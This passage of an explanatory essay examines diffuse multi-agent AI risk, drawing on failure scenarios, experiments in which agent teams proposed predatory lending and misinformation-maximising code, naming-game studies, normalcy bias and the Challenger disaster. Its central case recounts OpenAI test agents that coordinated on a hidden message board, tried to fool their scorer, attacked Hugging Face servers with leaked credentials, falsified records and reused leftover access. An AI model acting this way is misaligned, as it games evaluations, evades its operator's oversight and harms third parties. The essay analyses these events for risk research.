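# Why diffuse multi-agent AI risk may be underestimated

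## What does it mean to say that diffuse multi-agent AI risk is underestimated?

Diffuse multi-agent AI risk is the possibility that many AI agents, working for different people and organisations, will together cause a serious harm to which each contributes only a little. The worry is mostly about power in a broad sense. Agents that do their jobs well tend to be given more money, computing power, access to other systems and say in decisions, and their combined power may become very large without anyone having chosen this. Since about 2019, several researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have argued that people are badly placed to notice such a process, and some add that people underestimate it.

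*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop, in which the system plans how to advance a task, acts through its tools, observes what happened, and repeats. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can change it or switch it off. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows. Editing the same calendar or document is enough to link them, so a multi-agent system can form without anyone designing it. It may have one operator or thousands, and its agents may compete, for example by bidding against each other for the same goods.

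Suppose that 500 firms each use an AI agent to buy supplies and let it commit $20,000 a month without a human signature (these figures are invented). Prices fall and deliveries arrive on time, so every quarter each firm's purchasing manager raises the limit by 10%. The first increase is only $2,000, too small to take to the board. After five years, each agent's limit is about $135,000, and together the 500 agents can commit about $67 million a month, up from $10 million.

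By then, many of the firms have let their human buyers go. Suppliers have worked out which contract terms the agents accept and have rebuilt their sales around those terms, often using agents of their own. If most of the purchasing agents run on the same underlying model, they will probably favour the same sellers, and a small supplier that the model rates poorly may lose hundreds of customers at once. Who gets to sell in this market now depends largely on the agents, although each manager approved only a series of spending limits.

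Here, *accumulation* means growth in what a group of agents holds or directs, whether money, computing power, access, authority or influence. In the example, it is the rise from $10 million to $67 million, together with a dependence that is harder to measure. A *diffuse risk* is the risk of a large harm made up of many small contributions, none of them alarming alone. Neither term implies that any agent has a plan or wants power, and the purchasing agents in the example only have to be good at their job.

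The example is some way ahead of current practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found mostly internal assistants, whose output a person could review, and narrowly restricted agents for customers. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several of its business functions. These findings come from conversations rather than a survey, but they do mean that the claim about underestimation is largely about future deployments.

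### Three claims in one

People who call this risk underestimated are usually making three claims. The harm claim is that accumulation of this kind could do serious damage. The concealment claim is that four features of the process hide it: things look normal while it goes on, no culprit stands out, each step is small and reasonable, and so many parties share responsibility that none feels much of it. The neglect claim is that, because of this concealment, people give the risk too little probability, attention or preparation.

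Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, the spending limits might climb for five years without anyone adding up the increases, but if the only result were cheaper office chairs, the growth would be hidden and harmless. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares slowly building AI risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can do irreversible damage. Emissions are closer to the reverse case, harm with little concealment, because scientists measure the total and publish it.

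A real harm can also be imperceptible without being neglected. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, gives the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small for the eater to notice, but over time it can damage mental health. Regulators require testing, so the eater doesn't have to notice the lead. If someone could measure the spending authority of purchasing agents as a laboratory measures lead, it would matter much less what was hidden from the individual manager.

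Risks can be neglected for reasons other than concealment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that people underrate these risks, calling them "systematically underappreciated and understudied". It offers two explanations. Systems of many advanced agents were still rare or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and researchers were already busy with the unsolved problems of single agents. Neither explanation is among the four features, so even good evidence of neglect would leave the concealment claim unproven. The claim of neglect is also the judgement of people who work on the problem, and they do not support it with a measurement of what anyone believes.

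Underestimating the probability of a risk is different from preparing too little for it. A probability estimate is too low only if it is lower than the evidence supports, which is hard to judge for an unprecedented event. Preparation can be inadequate even when the estimate is about right. A regulator might correctly put the chance of serious trouble at one in twenty and still fail to act, because it would bear the burden of acting this year, while a successor would face the trouble if it came.

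### Noticing the process and tracing its cause

The four features make it harder to notice the accumulation in time to act, and harder to establish afterwards which agents and operators brought about the outcome. Reid and colleagues draw a similar distinction among the practices of governing agents. They define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that responsible people can interpret it and intervene, and attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome.

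People can notice a collective change without being able to trace who caused it, or the reverse. Suppose an industry body collected the spending limits of all five hundred firms every month. It would see the total rise from the first year, but it could not name the firm that had caused the market's dependence on agents, because no firm did so by itself. Suppose instead that every firm kept perfect records. An auditor could trace any order to the agent that placed it and the manager who set that agent's limit, but the total might still go unnoticed because nobody is responsible for adding up limits across firms.

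The 2010 "flash crash", which Critch and Russell cite as a real case of diffuse responsibility, shows that responsibility for harm can be diffuse even when the harm is sudden and obvious. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No single party was primarily responsible, but people managed to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. The case supports the idea that many automated systems can do harm without a culprit, but it provides little evidence about slow change that looks normal.

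Attribution can fail inside one organisation too. *No One to Blame* (2026), which identifies nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI breaks down, describes how roles, teams and levels of management can share responsibility until no one is answerable for a bad outcome. Agents that create other agents lengthen the chain of responsibility. As an extreme case, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, the harm may be visible, but the usual search for a responsible person finds nobody.

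Apparent normality and small steps mainly make a problem harder to perceive, while shared responsibility and the lack of a culprit mainly make it harder to attribute. This division is rough, because the lack of a culprit may also delay perception if people tend to notice a problem by noticing who is causing it, and shared responsibility may allow a process to continue even when everyone can see it.

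### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an AI catastrophe might be hard to recognise from the inside owes much to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay describes what could happen if developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend, though Christiano did not think this failure was the most likely outcome. In the first half, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and these measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Christiano wrote that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". For a while people really do get richer, the systems also learn to make things look prosperous, and the loss of control resembles ordinary corporate lobbying.

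The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that tend to expand their own influence. Early on they gain it mostly by being useful and looking innocuous. The purchasing agents would fit that description too, although nothing in that example requires them to seek influence. This half ends in an obvious breakdown, with automated systems failing one after another. Christiano also expected that people would broadly understand the danger beforehand, but thought they might fail to respond because its size is hard to pin down and precautions are expensive. He added that if operators fix small failures promptly, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning. The essay therefore only partly supports the concealment claim, because much of what it predicts is underpreparation by people who have a fair idea of what is going on.

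Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shifts the emphasis to the question of blame. In its main story, the "Production Web", software takes over the work of managers, firms that automate outcompete firms that don't, and the automated firms trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from outside. Customers enjoy cheap goods throughout. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and it is hard to build a legal case while consumers keep benefiting. In the end the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

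Critch then varies the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate instead of falling behind, and the outcome is the same. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to run to completion whichever agent carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. He offers two explanations of the Production Web, which he regards as compatible. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure did it by gradually excluding people from control. Which explanation one prefers affects the choice of remedy. If a single firm in the purchasing example withdraws its agent, the total falls by a fifth of one per cent and the firm may pay more than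 its rivals. Changing the competitive pressure, or the rules for all five hundred firms, would affect the process itself.

Two years later, Critch and Russell turned the same idea into a decision tree. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for creating the technology that did the harm. If no such group exists, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility", whatever anyone intended. In their retelling of the Production Web, the harm is hard to notice as well as hard to blame on anyone. The automated firms shift from helpful to harmful so gradually that people can hardly perceive the change or organise against it, and eventually it becomes irreversible.

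Kasirzadeh calls the gradual route *accumulative* existential risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot undo. A *decisive* existential risk, by contrast, is the chance of an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The paper compares the accumulative kind to the frog in slowly heating water. The damage that accumulates in Kasirzadeh's account consists of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust. In the purchasing example, authority accumulates instead, and it may do so while everything measurable improves, which is arguably harder to spot than a run of disruptions. The evidence in all these texts consists mainly of stories and analogies, which can show that a path to disaster is coherent but not how likely it is.

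Few of them are about cooperating agents. Christiano mentions an economy of interacting agents, but only as one form that influence-seeking might take, and it could also take the form of a single computer. Kasirzadeh writes about how social harms interact. Critch's firms depend on trade with one another but have no joint plan. Hammond and colleagues do address groups of agents, and sort their failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete). They warn that a group could develop dangerous abilities or goals that "cannot be ascribed to any individual" member. The purchasing agents could accumulate their $67 million without any of this, if each did what its own firm asked.

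*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that the warnings of Hammond and colleagues have since come true. Among its examples is a group of OpenAI's agents that coordinated through a hidden message board while they attacked another company, Hugging Face. Those agents had a single operator and an identifiable victim, so the case is evidence that groups of agents can act in ways their operator did not sanction, but much weaker evidence about harm that accumulates slowly across hundreds of operators. It is also relevant to whether operators notice what their agents are doing, because OpenAI at one point cleared the message board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson also thinks that AI laboratories and outside evaluators underestimate *correlated* failures, in which many agents go wrong together because they share a model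 or an environment, but that claim is about sudden failures rather than slow accumulation.

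## Do groups of AI agents produce outcomes that their members' behaviour does not predict?

Together, the 500 purchasing agents could spend the sum of their individual limits. Groups of agents would be harder to assess if they also did things that their members would not do alone. Developers mostly test one agent at a time, so they could approve every agent in a group and still miss what the group would do.

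### Teams that behaved worse than a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models. The agents in each team, which they call an AI organisation, have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal.

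Ten of the twelve tasks took place in a simulated consultancy. The researchers based each one on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency and wrote a client request that could tempt a consultant into similar misconduct. In one, a regional bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal.

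The other two tasks were programming jobs, which a project manager agent divided among coding agents that approved each other's work. The first was to build a news recommender from data in which false stories attracted more views on average. The second was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

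The researchers gave every result a utility score for how well it met the business goal and an ethics score, both between 0 and 1. In the consultancy, a language model graded utility on six qualities borrowed from consulting competitions, such as innovation and cost savings, and ethics on eight criteria adapted from the developer's published document on how Claude should behave. For the programming jobs, the researchers ran the finished code on new data and measured either total views and the share of misinformation or the average cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed, depending on the job.

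They also tried to make the comparison fair by giving the single consultant the list of roles and telling it to simulate a discussion among them, and by letting the single programmer work through more rounds than each team member.

On average, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. When Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 for the bank, the single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers, saying this would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, and it included a plan to minimise scrutiny from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

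Single agents refused requests more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of their lead in ethics. On the original seven-point scale, the lead was 2.92 points, and it was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals. Crowdworkers also rated 74 proposals without being told which system had written each one. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The language model's averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was smaller in the crowdworkers' ratings but still large.

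The transcripts suggest two causes. First, the work was divided up, so an agent making financial projections or searching the web saw only its own part, and it usually ignored ethical limits that were not in its instructions. Second, agents with a wider view raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and eventually stopped writing to them. Reviewers did little to help. One coding agent that had developed a fairly balanced way of ranking news still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues liken this to diffusion of responsibility among people.

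The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows Shen and colleagues' estimates of the organisation's average score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

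With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was just as large as before in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models showed a difference in only some scenarios, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, often could not send emails in the right format. Across a sample of 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, how the agents were organised made little difference.

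The study shows that a team can behave worse than the model it runs on. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. Better training of individual models also seems to remove much of the problem in some settings. Each team produced one proposal or program, which a client could inspect before using. Because the harm was in one place, the study provides little evidence about harm spread across many operators.

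### How the size of a group matters

Shen and colleagues compared one agent with teams of up to 16. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied much larger groups, using a far simpler task, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026).

The agents play a naming game. Two agents, picked at random, each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the group. Nobody asks the group to agree on a word, but agents tend to repeat what has worked, and almost every group ends up using only one word.

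Calling a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups, so the researchers simulated the agents. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, and the simulated agents chose at random with those probabilities. The simulations covered four models and eleven pairs of words, and every group consisted of copies of a single model.

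Researchers measured each agent's own preference by the word it chose before it had any memories. Groups of 24 agents often settled on a word that did not match this preference. Some groups amplified a slight preference, some developed a strong preference although their members had none, and some settled on the word that their members had initially disliked. Between "her" and "his", individual agents had almost the same initial preference whichever model they ran on. But groups of Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents converged on "his".

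Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that ended with "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but only groups of six or more reversed that preference, so a developer who tested five agents would have missed the reversal.

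For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with a formula for how the mix of memories changes over time, which can be written as

$$\frac{ds_m}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} T_m(a,b)\, s_a s_b - s_m$$

Here, $s_m$ is the share of agents that have memory $m$, and $T_m(a,b)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $a$ will have memory $m$ after it meets an agent with memory $b$. The sum adds the agents that arrive at memory $m$, and the last term subtracts those that leave it. When arrivals and departures balance for every memory, the shares stop changing, and nearly always all the agents then use the same word. For most combinations of model and words, either only one word is stable once everyone uses it, or both are and the starting conditions favour one of them. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can still lead to the less favoured word, but in a large group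 these chance effects average out.

Flint and colleagues derived every group outcome from the choices of individual agents, which complicates the idea that members' behaviour does not predict the group's. The usual kind of test, which asks a single agent with no history what it prefers, failed to predict the result. A tester who knew how the agent would respond to every possible history could have predicted it. Testing every history is feasible for 1,365 memories, but not for an agent that reads documents and emails all day.

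*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also varied group size, from 20 to 500 agents, using three models and three pairs of opinions. The study distinguishes the pull of the majority on an agent from the agent's own leaning towards one opinion. As groups grew, the majority's pull stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. Large groups are therefore probably at least as likely as small ones to settle on an opinion that their members would not choose alone.

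Both papers call these results misalignment, which sounds worse than what Flint and colleagues measured. According to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London, where two of the researchers work, the word here means a mismatch between what the agents prefer individually and what the group settles on. It does not mean that the group went against human values. The senior researcher, Andrea Baronchelli, concludes more generally that one agent's safety does not guarantee the safety of a group. The experiments support that as a warning against testing agents only individually, but the outcome they measured, agreement on a word, is harmless.

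### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents did do harm by breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

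OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

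On the evening of July 8, one agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they could have had a perfect score by submitting those answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read through their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. So they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there.

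A few agents did much of the coordinating. The one that posted the first message passed its notes to another, PHASEONE[big], which had the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents close to the end of their budgets and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks.

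Other agents directed the attack itself and divided the work into "lanes". The group also developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, but these sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to give up its own chance of success so that others could learn something. This is good evidence that the message board changed what the agents could do, although nobody ran the same agents without it.

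On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day, the agents confirmed they could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report (2026).

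The investigators had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records in private datasets | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
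| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with the test, and far fewer joined because another agent had told them to.

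Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". But another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised system, which the group then dropped. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

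Not all of this behaviour first arose in the group. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also sometimes rewarded models in training after they got around obstacles by unintended means. Someone who had studied single agents closely might have predicted the cheating, though perhaps not its scale.

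Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, two days after the main attack began, and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on July 20 it found evidence linking them to the attack.

According to OpenAI, agents first left notes for one another in May, and an internal team saw an agent using a message board around May 26, eight weeks before the company made the connection. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using such a board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. After the agents' traffic crashed the software store in early July, OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. Anderson states that the company cleared the board without detecting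 it. This is true of the leaders in charge of incident response, who did not yet know what the board meant, but not of the staff who had investigated it in June.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities in these tests, so it ran the agents without the cyber safeguards, standard instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products. Ordinary security monitoring stayed on and produced the alerts. OpenAI later ran the automatic review on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged them. The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for ChatGPT.

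The incident is weak evidence that diffuseness itself hides harm, because one company ran every agent and could shut them all down. The victim noticed within days. OpenAI was slow because it had removed some of its safeguards and because staff who saw the warning signs did not think them serious enough to stop the test.

The account of what the agents did also has flaws. The investigators relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several of these agents' errors and expect there were others. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified small parts of their own records.

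### A slow case in the petrol market

Pricing software spread slowly among German petrol stations, across many businesses. It has a much narrower job than the agents at OpenAI, and nobody claims that it intended anything. But each station owner made an ordinary decision to buy a product, so this case resembles that of the purchasing agents more than the Hugging Face attack does.

The software became widely available in 2017, but there was no public record of which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used stations' prices to infer which ones had adopted it. They looked for structural breaks, or abrupt shifts, in features of each station's pricing that the software was likely to change. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method detected adoption rather than random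 changes.

Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could still mislead. For example, owners might have bought it because they already expected higher profits. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues addressed this by using adoption by a brand's headquarters. A head office's decision makes a station more likely to get the software, but has less to do with conditions on that station's own street. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument.

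Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had simply helped owners manage costs or predict demand, a station with no rivals should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, as two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, concluded in a later article. Testing one station's software in isolation would not have revealed this.

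Prices alone can't show how it happened. The programs may have learned that undercutting a rival was unprofitable, or the stations may have bought similar products that reacted to each other similarly. Whether either would break competition law is a separate question from whether drivers paid more.

This is also better evidence about concealment than the Hugging Face attack. Drivers could see every price, but not what it would have been without the software. In their working paper of December 2020, about three years after the software spread, the economists describe their study as the first empirical analysis of the link between algorithmic pricing and competition. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) attributes the lack of earlier evidence partly to firms rarely disclosing what pricing technology they use.

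However, officials were discussing the risk of algorithmic collusion before anyone had measured it in this market. Clark and Ershov cite a 2017 report on algorithms and collusion by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and a 2019 report by the French and German competition authorities. This supports the claim that such effects are hard to see, but counts against the claim that nobody thinks about them.

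None of these studies measures whether cooperating agents accumulate resources or influence over the long run. The consultancy teams finished when they had written a proposal, and the naming games ended when the agents agreed on a word. The petrol study tracked margins for longer, but the money went to the station owners, and the study did not measure whether the software gained any authority over the business.

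The Hugging Face incident includes a small example of accumulation. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The access had outlasted the agents that first obtained it, though only by days. To find out whether something similar happens in ordinary business over several years, researchers would have to record what agents at many firms can spend, open and approve, and do so again as operators extend those permissions.

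## Why do people treat warning signs as normal?

Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff at OpenAI traced a security alert to agents using a message board and let the test continue. In hindsight, this looks like *normalcy bias*, the tendency to disbelieve or play down signs that normal conditions are ending. If the bias is common and strong, people could have evidence of a dangerous accumulation and still expect next year to be much like this one. Most research on the bias concerns floods, storms and fires. It clearly shows that people are slow to respond to warnings, but there is much weaker evidence that disbelief is the reason.

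### Where the idea comes from

Dynes and Quarantelli (1973) argued in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* that people tend to hear warnings in company, and then look at what others are doing to decide whether the danger is real. Officials often assume that people will act on warnings directly, which Dynes and Quarantelli considered mostly wrong. Before a flood in Denver, 52% of 278 families got their first warning from radio or television, and two-thirds of those heard it with other relatives present. One study found that only 9% of households tried to check with officials. Communities with a tradition of coping with disasters had a strong tendency to play down the next one.

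Disaster researchers call this checking *milling*. Ripley (2005), in *How to Get Out Alive*, cites a study by the sociologist Thomas Drabek, who found that most people told to leave before a hurricane or flood check with four or more sources first. Ripley also interviewed Michael Lindell, a hazards researcher at Texas A&M University, who considers initial disbelief reasonable because most people never experience a disaster. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* describes normalcy bias as a habit that usually stops people worrying about small things but delays evacuation in an emergency. On this view, it is reasonable to expect normality at first, but the expectation becomes a bias when people keep it despite the evidence.

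### How people respond to warnings

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed nearly 900 people who had escaped from the World Trade Center. According to Ripley, they waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. At least 70% talked to other people before trying to leave. Disbelief was only one cause of delay. Some survivors were helping colleagues, and many in the second tower were following instructions to stay where they were.

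In other emergencies, most people did not leave at all. *When Disaster Strikes* (Robinson and Higgins, 2012) reports that 82% of those involved in a 1990 chemical fire in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, did not evacuate. Workers there thought, from past experience, that the fire would not affect them. When Hurricane Carla threatened the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, 55% of the population stayed despite four days' warning, according to Dynes and Quarantelli.

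Knowing what to do may not be enough. Hiroshima Prefecture began a disaster education campaign after a landslide killed 75 people in 2014. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. Yet only 0.74% of people evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018.

These percentages measure what people did, and people can stay for good reasons. Dynes and Quarantelli note that most residents stay when disaster threatens and often prepare together, for example by boarding up houses or moving shop stock to upper floors, which they regard as a reasonable response. The Hiroshima figure probably includes many people whose homes were never in danger. In the Japanese city of Iwanuma, the 2011 tsunami arrived 70 minutes after the earthquake, yet some coastal residents did not leave. *Risk of mortality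 during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* found that older people with stronger social ties tended to be more likely to die that day. This may have been because they tried to help others, in which case they presumably believed the warning.

The form of the warning also matters. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station. Evacuation took up to nine minutes when passengers heard only an alarm, and between one and seven minutes when spoken messages, staff directions or visual displays were added. Much of the delay may therefore come from people not knowing what an alarm means, which is easier to fix than a general refusal to believe in danger.

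Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias develops after the event, when people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong while they face an alert. This is a serious problem for evidence from survivors, because waiting looks like denial if a disaster follows and like good judgement if the storm changes course. The same caution applies to the staff at OpenAI, whose decision looks worse because of what the agents did next.

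### Where the 80% figure comes from

Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. They cite Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a short article that gives about 70% and doesn't connect the number to any study. It lists four sources at the end, including *Time*, which published Ripley's article.

Ripley writes that 10–15% of people in disasters stay calm and act quickly, another 15% or less become hysterical, and the vast majority do very little. Gizmodo may have gotten its number by subtracting the first two groups from the total, which leaves about 70%. Or it may have misread NIST's finding that 70% of survivors spoke to others before leaving.

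Robinson and Higgins state that 65–80% of victims become indecisive and behave as if "stunned and bewildered", and they credit a 1994 book by the psychologist John Leach. The description predates Leach's book. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, whose *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951) divided people's reactions into phases, estimated that a majority of victims were stunned and bewildered. Leach's later articles offer little support for a precise figure. *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004) starts from witness reports, and *Survival psychology* (2011) reviews testimony and experiments on attention and memory but gives no figure for the share of people who freeze.

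Even a reliable figure for stunned victims would not measure normalcy bias, because a passenger who sits motionless in a burning plane is in shock and may never have received a warning to dismiss. Dynes and Quarantelli also dispute that such shock is common, citing a survey of a disaster area in which at most 14% of respondents may have shown its early stages. After one tornado, 43% of the men in the affected area searched for missing people within six hours. None of these sources ties the 80% figure to a measurement of how many people disbelieve warnings, so it is best ignored.

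### Accepted flaws and lucky escapes

People can also stop treating something as a warning sign because they have seen it before and no disaster followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven.

The shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed by rubber O-rings. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged these rings, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage, concluded that it was within a safe margin and approved the next flight. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as an anomaly. Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The night before the launch, engineers at the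 company that made the boosters did advise against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

A resident who ignores a flood warning because of normalcy bias knows that a flooded street is abnormal but doesn't expect one. Normalisation of deviance changes the standard itself. The shuttle engineers came to see the damage as acceptable, so they no longer treated it as a reason not to launch. Better warnings might help the resident, but they would do less for an organisation that already treats the warning as routine. Shifting baselines, in which people's sense of what is normal moves with recent experience, can have a similar effect without any formal approval.

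Near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not, make this kind of acceptance easier. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge them. Participants, who included NASA staff, read about a manager who had skipped some checks on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be aligned with the sun. In a third, the flaw destroyed the mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated the manager in the near miss much like the one in the success and well above the one in the failure.

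In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a rover on Mars through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar conditions by luck were more willing than the others to drive on, even though they had more information about the danger.

The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Because they controlled what each participant read, their results are clearer evidence of a cause than interviews with survivors. However, no participant was in danger or stood to lose a real spacecraft.

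A safe return is some evidence that a design is safe, but it is a mistake to give it too much weight, because even a rocket that fails one time in ten will usually survive its next flight.

### When expecting normality is an error

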